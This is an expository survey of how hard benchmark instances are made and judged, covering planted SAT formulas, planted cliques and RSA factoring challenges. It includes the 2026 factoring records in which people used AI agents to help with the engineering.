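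Solvers that work clause by clause do far worse, because an equation determines nothing until two of its three variables have values. Haanpää and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially for three systematic solvers and two local search solvers. The parity formulas were the hardest of the families they compared, which included the balanced and deceptive ones. *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers* (2021) reports exponential growth for every optimizer tested, with the steepest growth for a quantum machine from D-Wave. In *Two-Thread Coverage MCTS for SAT and XSAT* (2026), a new search-based solver solved all 20 planted parity formulas with 300 variables, but the median time was 90 seconds and the slowest run took 52 minutes.

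Some solvers look for parity equations among the clauses and apply elimination to them. Haanpää and colleagues tried two ways of hiding these equations. The simpler one adds the same extra literal to every clause, plus a few clauses that force this literal to be false. It defeated the solver march_dl, which had solved the plain equations very quickly, but it hardly slowed another solver, EqSatz. The stronger one replaces selected variables x with "x and y", where y is a new variable, and it slowed EqSatz considerably. At the 2005 SAT Competition, no solver in the second stage solved a formula made this way from 230 original variables.

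Neither disguise protects the solution from someone who knows how the formula was built. Setting every new variable y to true turns "x and y" back into x, and elimination then solves the original equations.

### How many clauses an attacker needs

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) combines these cases in one theory. It defines r as the smallest number of literals one must examine together in a clause to see any bias. This number is 1 for naive and deceptive formulas, 2 for balanced and two-sided ones, and 3 for parity formulas with three literals per clause. When r is at least 2, the known efficient methods for finding the hidden assignment, apart from elimination and similar algebraic methods, need about n^(r/2) clauses.

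For a parity-type formula with 1,000 variables, this is roughly 32,000 clauses, while a formula at density 4.27 has 4,270. With five literals per clause and r = 5, the number rises to about 30 million. Yet about 7,000 clauses, up to a constant factor, are enough to make the hidden assignment the only solution.

Feldman and colleagues proved that no *statistical algorithm* can do substantially better. Such an algorithm uses the clauses only to estimate averages over them. Most standard approaches are of this kind, including simulated annealing and convex optimization. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. It is also evidence that a candidate one-way function Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000 is hard to invert, because inverting it is a closely related planted problem.

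Gaussian elimination isn't a statistical algorithm, and it solves parity formulas with far fewer clauses than statistical algorithms need. The usual defence is to add a small fraction of random clauses. If these are completely random, the hidden assignment will violate about one in eight of them, so a grader can no longer require a solution that satisfies every clause. Krzakala and colleagues prefer to mix in some clauses with exactly two literals true under the hidden assignment, which therefore still satisfies them. Their formula implies that, at density 4.27, the hidden assignment stays hard to find by local search or message passing if such clauses make up less than about 30% of the total.

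*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several hidden solutions at chosen distances from one another. It uses error-correcting codes to select the clauses and proves similar limits for statistical algorithms. Elimination still solves these formulas unless the maker adds noise, and no one has proved that they are hard in general.

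### Model RB

Ke Xu and Wei Li instead gave each variable more possible values as the problem grows. The website *Forced Satisfiable CSP and SAT Benchmarks of Model RB* describes instances with n variables that each take one of about n^0.8 values. The generator repeatedly picks two variables and forbids a quarter of their possible pairs of values, but never the pair used in the hidden solution. The number of constraints is set so that an unplanted instance would have about one solution on average.

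Each instance in the largest published set has 59 variables with 26 possible values each, linked by 669 constraints. Written as an ordinary formula, an instance has 1,534 true-or-false variables and 132,295 clauses. Planting leaves a trace here too, because the constraints forbid a variable's hidden value about 4% less often than its other values. But that difference is about half the size of the random variation in the counts, so counting gives only a weak hint.

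Fifty-five solvers attempted some of these formulas at the 2004 SAT Competition, with a ten-minute limit. Two formulas with 760 variables were solved by 28 and 27 solvers, two with 945 variables by eight and five, and the two with 1,150 variables by one each. No solver solved anything larger. These results are over twenty years old and don't show what current solvers can do. Xu and Li also proved that a simple kind of systematic search takes exponential time on almost all unplanted instances.

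### Generators tuned against solvers

Balyo and Chrpa used a tuning program to search for the generator settings that produce the hardest formulas. Their generator keeps a random clause with probability p₁, p₂ or p₃, depending on whether the hidden solution makes one, two or three of its literals true. The program adjusted these probabilities and the density for 15 hours to make a chosen solver fail on the smallest possible formulas. Balyo and Chrpa then tested each resulting set of settings on 410 new formulas with 50 to 600 variables and a ten-minute limit. The solvers included ProbSAT, which uses local search, and Lingeling and Glucose, which are systematic.

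| Recipe | Solved by ProbSAT | Solved by Lingeling | Solved by Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanted, near the threshold | 410 | 294 | 284 |
| Weighted with q = 0.3 | 142 | 365 | 406 |
| Tuned against ProbSAT | 2 | 409 | 410 |
| Tuned against Glucose | 410 | 310 | 293 |
| Tuned against four solvers, with p₂ and p₃ tied to p₁ | 218 | 288 | 301 |

ProbSAT failed on almost all the formulas tuned against it, including small ones, while Glucose solved every one. These formulas are deceptive because, according to the published probabilities, each literal agrees with the hidden assignment only 38% of the time. Setting each variable to the value that appears less often in its literals would therefore be right for about 88% of the variables. Tuning against Glucose did not produce formulas that were harder for it than unplanted ones.

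The recipe in the last row was difficult for all the solvers. About 73.5% of its clauses have one true literal, 25% have three and only 1.5% have two, so the tuning program had arrived at parity equations with a little noise. This suggests an attack that none of the solvers tried, which is to treat every clause as a parity equation, choose 600 independent ones at random from a 600-variable formula, and solve them by elimination. All 600 are correct about once in 10,000 attempts, and an attempt takes a few milliseconds, so the search should finish in about a minute. Glucose solved no formula of this type with more than 460 variables. The attack becomes exponentially slower as formulas grow, and more noise would make it impractical at smaller sizes.

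### Where solvers stand

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Random SAT Instances*, tested Kissat, a recent systematic solver, on formulas with two hidden solutions that differ in half their variables. At 500 variables and density 4.5, Kissat took about 150 seconds. From 800 variables upwards it usually failed to finish within an hour, and WalkSAT reached its limit of 100 million flips at about 700 variables. Small changes in how the formulas were generated greatly affected their difficulty. With 500 variables and four or more hidden solutions, Kissat finished in under a second, and with two hidden solutions at densities well above 4.5 it took about 0.2 seconds.

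Balyo and Chrpa report that local search solvers routinely solve unplanted formulas near the threshold with thousands of variables, when solutions exist. It is still possible to make planted formulas of about 1,000 variables that standard solvers fail to solve within an hour, but no one has proved, for any known method of making them, that a solver designed for that method would also fail.

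## When is a planted clique hard to find?

A maker can also hide a solution in a random network, and since the early 1990s theorists have studied how hard it is to find. The maker takes n points, called vertices, and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to join them with an edge. The maker then picks k vertices and adds every missing edge between them. The planted solution is the resulting *clique*, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another.

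A solver who sees only the finished graph can attempt *detection* or *recovery*. Detection means distinguishing the graph from one made by coin tosses alone, and recovery means naming the members of the clique. Checking a proposed clique of k vertices takes only k(k − 1)/2 look-ups.

Cliques also arise by chance. The largest one in a random graph of n vertices has about 2 log₂ n vertices, but this formula leaves out slower-growing terms, and for n = 10,000 its estimate of 27 is too high. The expected number of cliques with k vertices is the number of ways to choose k vertices, divided by 2^(k(k−1)/2). For n = 10,000, this is about 12 when k = 21 but only 1/400 when k = 22. A clique of 22 or more vertices is therefore almost certainly planted, and a solver with unlimited time could find it. But no known polynomial-time method succeeds until k is on the order of √n, which is 100 here.

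### Counting neighbours

The simplest method counts each vertex's neighbours and picks the k vertices with the most. In a random graph with 10,000 vertices, a vertex has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50. A clique member would already be joined to about half of the other members by chance, so planting the clique gives it about k/2 extra neighbours. For k = 100, the gain is 50, or one standard deviation. About half of the 100 members then have more than 5,050 neighbours, but so do nearly 1,600 ordinary vertices.

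The clique must have about 700 vertices to separate the two groups completely, because the gain must exceed the most extreme differences among 10,000 vertices. Kučera observed in 1995 that, in general, the method needs k to be a constant times √(n log n).

Detecting a planted clique is slightly easier than finding it. A clique of 100 adds about 2,475 edges to the graph, and the total number of edges has a standard deviation of about 3,535. A solver who answers "planted" whenever the total is above the midpoint between the expected totals with and without the clique is right about 64% of the time. Havlicek, Docter and Khot note in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (2026) that edge counting keeps some fixed advantage over random guessing when k = c√n, however small the constant c.

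### Using the whole graph

A *spectral* method combines information from all the vertices:

1. Give every vertex a random number.
2. Replace each vertex's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers minus the sum of the numbers at all other vertices.
3. Rescale and repeat until the pattern settles.
4. Take the k vertices whose numbers are largest in absolute size, then select every vertex joined to at least three-quarters of them.

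The settled pattern is the leading eigenvector of a table with +1 for each joined pair and −1 for each unjoined pair, and step 2 multiplies it by the largest eigenvalue. In a random graph, chance alignments make this eigenvalue about 2√n, or 200. A planted clique of k vertices raises it to about k + n/k if k is greater than √n, so a clique of 150 gives 217. At k = 100 the formula gives 200, the same as chance, and for smaller cliques the settled numbers carry almost no information about which vertices are members.

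Both methods stop working near √n for a similar reason. They add up about n random signs for each vertex, and such a sum typically differs from zero by about √n. The clique contributes about k signs that all agree, so random variation hides its contribution when k is much smaller than √n.

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov proved in 1998 that a spectral method recovers cliques of at least 10√n vertices. Deshpande and Montanari later reduced this minimum to √(n/e), about 0.61√n, with a message-passing method that takes about n² log n steps. The table gives the resulting sizes, though the limits for the last two methods become exact only as n grows.

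| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest clique by chance | 21 | 33 |
| Recovery by message passing | 61 | 607 |
| Detection by largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recovery by counting neighbours | about 700 | about 8,600 |

### Smaller cliques at a higher price

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also showed how to find smaller cliques by guessing some members. Suppose that n is 10,000, k is 50, and a solver guesses two vertices that both belong to the clique. Only about 2,500 ordinary vertices are joined to both, but all 48 remaining members are. Searching only these vertices raises the ratio of the clique's size to the square root of the number of vertices from one half to nearly one. A solver guessing pairs at random picks two members about once in 40,000 attempts. Each further guess improves the ratio by a factor of √2 and multiplies the number of attempts by about n/k.

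*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, September 2026) reduced this running time. The method places a small pattern, such as a tree, on the graph in every possible way. For each placement, it multiplies together the +1s and −1s of the pairs that the pattern links, then adds up the products. Placements inside the clique always contribute +1, while the others cancel on average. For a pattern with v vertices, the clique contributes about k^v and the noise is about n^(v/2), so the ratio of clique to noise is about (k/√n)^v.

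When k is below √n, this ratio shrinks as the pattern grows. But larger patterns come in more varieties, and adding up their signals can make up for the loss. Trees are numerous enough for this to work down to k = 0.61√n, the limit of message passing. Slightly richer patterns, which can contain loops, work down to 0.332√n. The table shows the exponent of n in the running time for a clique at a random location.

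| Clique size divided by √n | Earlier exponent | Exponent from Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.107 | 4.50 | 3.72 |

The 2.37 is the best exponent known in September for multiplying two n × n matrices. In October OpenAI proved that this exponent is at most 9/4, a result that *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains and extends. Using this bound in Kunisky and Mao's method lowers the 2.37 to 2.25.

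These improvements do not close the main gap, because the algorithms run in polynomial time only when the clique size is within a constant factor of √n. For a clique of λ√n vertices, the best running-time exponents grow roughly as log₂(1/λ). If the clique has n^0.4 vertices, λ is n^(−0.1), so the exponent grows as 0.1 × log₂ n and the running time exceeds every fixed power of n.

### Hard, but far from exponential

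Exhaustive search works for any clique too large to arise by chance. It checks every set of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices, which takes n^O(log n) steps, a *quasi-polynomial* running time. Faster matrix multiplication improves only the constant in the exponent. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives the time for finding a clique of fixed size k as n^(ωk/3), where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. With ω = 9/4, this is n^(0.75k), compared with n^k for naive search.

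A quasi-polynomial-time algorithm is too slow to count as efficient, but its running time grows much more slowly than exponential time. Doubling n multiplies n^(log₂ n) by 2n² but squares 2^n. For a million vertices, n^(log₂ n) is about 2^397, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every subset.

A graph with 10,000 vertices has about 10^67 sets of 22 vertices. A solver can avoid most of them by building cliques one vertex at a time and abandoning any that cannot grow. A random graph of this size contains about 2 × 10^20 cliques, so a search that visits each once takes around a hundredth of the operations estimated for factoring RSA-260. Guessing a few members first takes even fewer operations. Yet the graph takes 50 million bits to write down, compared with 862 for RSA-260, so planted cliques need enormous instances to reach a high security level. A graph with a million vertices already fills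 about 60 gigabytes.

### Evidence for the conjecture

The *planted clique conjecture* states that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a clique of n^(1/2−ε) vertices, for any fixed ε > 0. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) uses a stronger version, called "strongish", which rules out every algorithm with running time n^o(log n) for some clique size below √n. Exhaustive search would then be optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

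Nobody knows how to derive any version of the planted clique conjecture from P ≠ NP, so the evidence consists mainly of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail. Mark Jerrum gave the first such proof in 1992, for a Markov chain that moves from clique to clique by adding or removing a vertex at random, with a preference for larger cliques. This is weak evidence, because the chain also fails for cliques whose size is of order √n, which other methods find easily. Kunisky and Mao report that a variant of the chain succeeds at that size.

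The *sum-of-squares* hierarchy is a much broader family of algorithms. It replaces the search for a clique with a series of convex optimization problems, where level d takes n^O(d) time to solve. Researchers have proved that level d cannot find cliques smaller than n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)), where c is a constant. Kunisky and Mao point out that this bound does not quite cover every size that is small compared with √n.

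The proofs for statistical algorithms, which Feldman and colleagues also studied for planted formulas, concern related problems where the solver draws many samples from a distribution, rather than the original problem, where the solver gets a single graph. Havlicek and colleagues add that none of the existing lower bounds automatically extends to quantum algorithms.

Choosing the clique's location cleverly does not make it harder to find, because a solver can shuffle the vertices before starting. Hirahara and Shimizu proved in 2024 that an efficient algorithm for detecting a planted clique would yield an efficient one for finding it, so the two tasks are either both easy or both hard. Researchers have also shown that several statistical problems, such as finding a hidden dense block in a noisy table, are hard if planted clique is. A fast algorithm for any of them would therefore refute the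 planted clique conjecture.

### The low-degree rule and its exceptions

The remaining evidence comes from *low-degree polynomials*. A polynomial of degree D is a sum of terms that each depend on at most D edges, so the number of edges has degree 1 and the number of triangles has degree 3. Its *advantage* is the difference between its averages with and without a planted clique, divided by its standard deviation on random graphs. For the edge count with n = 10,000 and k = 100, the advantage is 2,475/3,535, or 0.7.

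By a popular rule of thumb, a problem is hard if the advantage of every polynomial of degree somewhat above log n vanishes as n grows. Cliques of n^(1/2−ε) vertices meet this condition. Counting the 22-vertex cliques in the example would reveal a planted one, but the count is a polynomial of degree 231. In *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, Chen and Li (2026) list more than a dozen kinds of problem where the rule matches the best known algorithms. They also note that statistical algorithms and low-degree tests have nearly the same power under mild conditions, so the two kinds of evidence are not independent.

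Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, cite planted parity equations as an exception to the rule, because Gaussian elimination solves them although low-degree polynomials have no advantage. Elimination fails when the equations are noisy, so Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that the rule holds for noisy problems whose distribution treats all vertices alike. Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, used a loophole in the conjecture's definition of noise to refute its original wording, and showed that the symmetry condition is necessary. Buhai and colleagues then constructed noisy, symmetric graphs on which polynomials have zero advantage up to a degree close to n, although an algorithm recognizes the graphs in n^O(log n) time.

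That left the conjecture standing for polynomial-time algorithms until Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved it. In Mao's graphs a hidden algebraic formula decides every edge, yet any small set of edges looks exactly like coin tosses. The test that recognizes them works as follows:

1. Choose a few "anchor" vertices, in proportion to log n, and about √n others.
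2. For each of the others, write a string of bits recording which anchors it is joined to.
3. Lengthen each string by adding products of its bits.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether any lengthened string is a sum of others.

Such a string almost never exists in a random graph but almost always exists in a planted one, even after the maker re-tosses the coin for a small fixed share of the pairs. The whole test takes about n² steps. Mao arrived at the construction through several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6 and used GPT 6 to speed up the test.

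None of these counterexamples helps to find a planted clique. The graph examples depend on algebraic structure that their inventors built in, and nobody has found anything similar in a planted clique. But the counterexamples show that a low-degree calculation alone cannot certify that a generator's instances are hard. The risk of error is greatest for new generators, whose structure few people have examined.

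The rule does have a proof in some settings. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) proved it for strings of bits whose order doesn't matter, in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, and Chen and Li proved it for many patterns in graphs with few edges. In those cases noise removes the evidence, so no test can succeed, however slow. But exhaustive search would still detect a clique of n^0.4 vertices after moderate noise, so the clique's hardness, if real, comes from the amount of computation needed rather than a lack of information.

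### Encryption from a hidden clique

If planted cliques are hard to find, one-way functions exist, as in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt. Public-key encryption also needs a trapdoor, and in 2010 Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson left open whether the standard planted clique problem could help provide one. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can when combined with a second assumption.

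The second assumption concerns linear equations that each involve only a few of the variables, with a small share of the right-hand sides replaced by random values. The owner of the key plants a clique in a graph and turns the graph into a public list of which variables appear in which equations. Encrypted messages are noisy equations built on this list, and the owner uses the clique as a trapdoor to read them. An eavesdropper who cannot detect the clique cannot tell the list from one made from a purely random graph, and the second assumption then implies that the equations look random. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from the second assumption alone.

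The clique assumption is stronger than the standard conjecture because it also rules out algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time, but weaker because it need only hold for one clique size n^δ with δ below 1/2. Ghosal and colleagues note that δ = 0.001 would be enough. A value that small has only theoretical meaning, since a clique of n^0.001 vertices exceeds 2 log₂ n only once the graph has about 2^15,000 vertices.

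Changing the graph to make a scheme more convenient can also make the scheme insecure. In 2016 Hudoba proposed an encryption scheme inspired by the problem of finding a planted clique in a modified random graph. An attack published in 2024 recovers the scheme's secret key in polynomial time.

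## How good a ladder are factoring challenges?

Unlike planted formulas and cliques, factoring has a public series of fixed instances that people have been attacking for 35 years. In 1991, RSA Data Security published 41 numbers of 100 to 500 decimal digits, in steps of ten. Numbers from a later round are named by length in bits rather than digits, so RSA-768 (768 bits) is smaller than RSA-260 (260 digits, or 862 bits).

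The company closed the challenge in 2007. Scientific American's *record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reported that the team that factored RSA-768 two years later was too late for a $50,000 prize. Solvers kept factoring the numbers anyway. Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego, who worked on two of the records, told SciTechDaily that cryptographers need regular records to keep their key-size recommendations up to date.

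The challenge numbers are closely spaced in size up to 500 digits, but the next ones have 617 digits, or 2,048 bits, and should take about 1,000 times as much work to factor. Anyone can fill such a gap by multiplying two properly chosen primes, and the product should be as hard to factor as an official number of that size.

### Choosing the primes

The usual way to find large primes, described in lecture slides from the ENS in Paris, is to draw large random numbers until one is prime. An 896-bit product needs two 448-bit primes, and someone who tries only odd numbers finds each one after about 155 attempts on average.

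The primes must also resist several special methods, which Kohl (2019), in *FactInt*, and other software packages offer alongside the general ones. The example from the start, 8633 = 89 × 97, would be a poor choice at any size because it breaks two of these rules:

- The two primes should be equally long. The elliptic curve method finds small factors much faster than large ones. The largest factor it has found, according to LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, has 83 digits, while those of RSA-896 have 135.
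- They should not be close together. Fermat's method looks for a square slightly above the product that exceeds it by another square. It succeeds at once here, because 93² − 8633 = 16 = 4², which gives the factors 93 − 4 and 93 + 4.
- For each prime p, both p − 1 and p + 1 should have a large prime factor. Since 97 − 1 = 96 = 2⁵ × 3, the number 2⁹⁶ − 1 is divisible by 97. It is not divisible by 89, so its greatest common divisor with 8633 is 97. A solver can reach a suitable exponent without knowing p, by multiplying many small primes together.
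- The product should have no special form, such as a power of two minus one. A faster version of the number field sieve handles such numbers. Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, describe the 1,039-bit number 2¹⁰³⁹ − 1 as about ten times easier than RSA-768.

Two random primes of equal length almost always meet all four conditions. Fermat's method is fast only if the primes agree in roughly the first half of their digits. For a random 448-bit prime p, the chance that p − 1 has no prime factor above a trillion is less than one in a trillion. The maker's main concern is therefore whether the numbers used to generate the primes are truly random.

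### How the number field sieve works

When the primes are well chosen, a solver needs a general method. The computation this takes depends on the size of the product and hardly at all on which primes were used. The fastest published general method for numbers above about 100 digits is the *number field sieve*.

Kleinjung and colleagues explain the idea it shares with older methods, which is to find two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 8633, 95² leaves 392 = 2³ × 7², and 101² leaves 1568 = 2⁵ × 7². Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 784². 95 × 101 leaves 962, so 962² and 784² leave the same remainder. Therefore 8633 divides (962 − 784) × (962 + 784), or 178 × 1746, and the greatest common divisor of 178 and 8633 gives the factor 89. A random pair of this kind reveals a factor at least half the time.

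The method needs remainders that are *smooth*, meaning that all their prime factors are small. Smooth numbers become rare as numbers get longer, and the remainders in the older methods have about half as many digits as n. When n is large, the number field sieve works with pairs of numbers much smaller than these remainders. It has four stages.

The first stage is *polynomial selection*. In base 20, the digits of 8633 are 1, 1, 11 and 13, so the polynomial x³ + x² + 11x + 13 equals 8633 at x = 20. The polynomial x − 20 equals 0 at the same point, and both values are multiples of 8633. Each pair of whole numbers a and b gives two numbers to test for smoothness: a − 20b and a³ + a²b + 11ab² + 13b³. Some polynomials give smooth values much more often than others, so solvers search for good ones. For RSA-768, they considered at least 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs of polynomials.

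The second stage, *sieving*, collects pairs a and b for which both numbers are smooth. With a = −1 and b = 1, for example, the numbers are −21, which is −3 × 7, and 2. Each prime divides the values at regularly spaced positions, so a program can mark those positions one prime at a time and examine only the places with many marks. Computers can split this work without communicating.

The third stage is *linear algebra*. The solver notes which primes occur an odd number of times in each smooth pair, then looks for a set of pairs in which every prime occurs an even number of times overall. This means solving a system of parity equations like those in the planted formulas. The system is so large that solvers first reduce it, then use a method suited to tables that are mostly zeros. Many computers must exchange data throughout this stage.

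In the last stage, the solver takes square roots to turn such a set into the two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder. If these don't give a factor, the solver tries another set.

*Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the computing work for RSA-240. A summary by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, does the same for RSA-260. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU is a graphics processor, which can also run AI models.

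| | RSA-240 | RSA-260 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 76 core-years | 643 GPU-days |
| Sieving | 794 core-years | 3,813 GPU-days |
| Linear algebra | 83 core-years | 467 GPU-days |
| Smooth pairs found, without duplicates | 6.0 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Rows in the final table | 282 million | 656 million |

These stages give factoring more structure than the description "nearly structureless" suggests. A solver still learns nothing from a wrong guess at a factor, but someone running the sieve can count the smooth pairs and estimate how much work remains. Kleinjung and colleagues also used near misses, keeping pairs that were smooth except for a few larger primes because they could combine these pairs later. This guidance is available only to a solver that knows the method, which people took decades to develop.

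### What the formula predicts

The expected number of steps for factoring n is

exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3) × (1 + o(1)) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a correction that shrinks to zero as n grows. Nobody knows the correction's value at practical sizes, and Boudot and colleagues warn that it makes the formula quite inaccurate. The usual approach is to set the correction to zero and use the formula only for ratios between sizes.

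For an 829-bit number such as RSA-250, ln n is 574.6 and the whole exponent is 54.84. For RSA-260, which has 862 bits, the exponent is 55.79, so factoring it should take e^(55.79 − 54.84) ≈ 2.6 times as much work. At 896 bits the exponent is 56.74, which gives 6.7 times the work of RSA-250. At 2,048 bits it is 81.02, which gives 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times the work at 896 bits.

Near 896 bits, each extra bit adds just under 3% to the work of factoring a semiprime, and about 25 extra bits double it. A challenge maker can therefore set the relative difficulty of a semiprime quite finely.

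| Number | Bits | Factored | Reported cost | Predicted work (RSA-250 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | about 1,500 core-years, sieving only | 0.16 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 953 core-years | 0.37 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 6.7 |
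| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | not listed | 6.5 |

The compute figure for RSA-250 comes from *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), and the figures for RSA-896 and RSA-270 come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records.

RSA-240 and RSA-250 provide the fairest test of the formula, because the same team factored both with the same software and reported the computing time for the same processor. Sieving and linear algebra together took 877 core-years for RSA-240 and about 2,700 for RSA-250, which is 3.1 times as much. The formula predicts 2.7. Between RSA-260 and RSA-896, the reported computing time rose by a factor of 2.2, compared with a prediction of 2.6. This comparison is weaker, because two different teams did the work and a GPU-year depends on the model of GPU.

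The prediction also fails when the method changes. RSA-240 should have taken 2.3 times as much work as RSA-768, but its sieving used only about half as many core-years. Newer processors explain part of the difference. Kleinjung and colleagues had also done about twice the sieving they needed for RSA-768, to make the linear algebra easier.

Extrapolating to 2,048 bits is riskier still. *Is RSA broken?* calls the factor of 3.5 × 10¹⁰ an order-of-magnitude ratio, because the ratio leaves out memory limits and the difficulty of linear algebra on huge tables. Published security levels for 2,048-bit numbers vary accordingly: *New RSA number factored* uses 107 bits and *Is RSA broken?* about 112, while the formula with o(1) set to zero gives 117. The highest implies about 1,000 times as much work as the lowest.

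### The records of 2026

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 on 3 September and said only that the method was "good old paper and pencil". In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the reporter presumed that Lu had tried dividing RSA-260 by randomly chosen primes.

That cannot be right, because there are about 10¹²⁷ primes of the right length. A billion computers, each testing a billion primes per second, would need about 10¹⁰⁹ seconds to test them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

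Lu published a technical account six days later. According to kjfriedo, Lu had used the number field sieve, in a heavily optimized version of the free program CADO-NFS that ran the sieving and linear algebra on GPUs. Cognition's Devin AI programming agents helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organize the computation. The main run took about two weeks, and Lu estimated the equivalent cost at about $414,000.

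Before the method was known, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. The formula gives a similar factor of 2.6, which would mean about 7,000 core-years on the 2020 processors. Each of Lu's 13.5 GPU-years therefore replaced about 500 core-years. Lu estimated that the new code had made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice.

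Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 sixteen days after Lu's post. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs and that the run took ten days. The run used up to 2,048 GPUs at a time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that these GPUs were otherwise idle. Lu then factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, in November.

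Both September records used the published algorithm, and the AI systems contributed engineering. The engineering took real ability, since nobody had publicly factored a larger challenge number in the six years after RSA-250. But neither record shows that a model found a better way to factor.

### Keys of 1,024 bits

The next size that matters in practice is 1,024 bits, which older systems still use. Kleinjung and colleagues thought in 2010 that an academic team could well factor a number of that size within a decade, but no one has publicly done so. By the formula, it would take about 200 times the work of RSA-250, which comes to 540,000 core-years, or 30 times the work of RSA-896, which comes to 900 GPU-years. At Lu's prices, the GPU time would cost about $28 million.

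On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers on 1,024-bit keys, but neither contains the factorization of a 1,024-bit number. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that AI agents did the work under human guidance and that the team included Heninger and Thomé.

The first paper concerns forging digital signatures, which doesn't require the factors. The attacker sends chosen messages to a device that holds the secret key and combines the signatures it returns. The attack needs about four billion such requests, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Another group had carried it out by September, using 1,380 core-years of computation over five months.

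Two DeepMind agents repeated the attack on the same test key, with a simulated signing device, using 391 core-years of computation. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. Antipov attributes the reduction in computation mainly to better code and organization. The paper estimates that factoring the key directly would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, in line with the formula.

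Factoring therefore takes more than 1,000 times as much computation as forgery for the same key. Forgery is easier because the solver can have a device sign chosen messages, and the signatures contain information that depends on the secret. A maker who wants a challenge to be as hard as factoring should publish only the product.

Many systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. The DeepMind team found that padding gives no protection against this attack if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. For attackers who control only 32 bytes, the team estimates that its new method is 1,600 times better than the previous best, but it has not run the method at realistic sizes.

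The second paper, *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014), is about factoring many keys of the same length. Don Coppersmith showed in 1993 that a solver can do part of the sieving once and reuse it for each number. *Batch NFS* calculates how much this saves on a specially designed circuit, measuring effort as chip area multiplied by time. With a large enough batch, the constant in the exponent falls from 1.976 for a single key to 1.704 per key. For 1,024-bit keys, the paper's formula gives a batch size of about six million, ignoring the unknown corrections.

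According to WATTBA, DeepMind's method would factor each additional 1,024-bit key with about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier batch methods need. Antipov adds that the shared preparation takes about as much computation as factoring one key, and that the saving is estimated from a mathematical model because nobody has implemented the method yet.

A solver who attacks many semiprimes of the same length together can share work among them. Anyone who generates semiprimes as test questions should therefore either rate their difficulty by the computation needed to factor them as a batch or publish only a few of each length.

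### A proven running time

The formula for the number field sieve's running time is heuristic. It assumes that the numbers in the sieve are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size, which experience supports but nobody has proved. *Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve* (2018) made the sieve easier to analyse by choosing the polynomial's coefficients partly at random.

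On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof that needs no such assumption. Its AI system Cogentic, a team of Gemini 4 agents, produced the proof from a single prompt. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal 2026) describes the result as an algorithm that factors every whole number within a time bound of the same form as the sieve's, with logarithms raised to the powers 1/3 and 2/3. In the best earlier proven bound, from 1992, both powers were 1/2.

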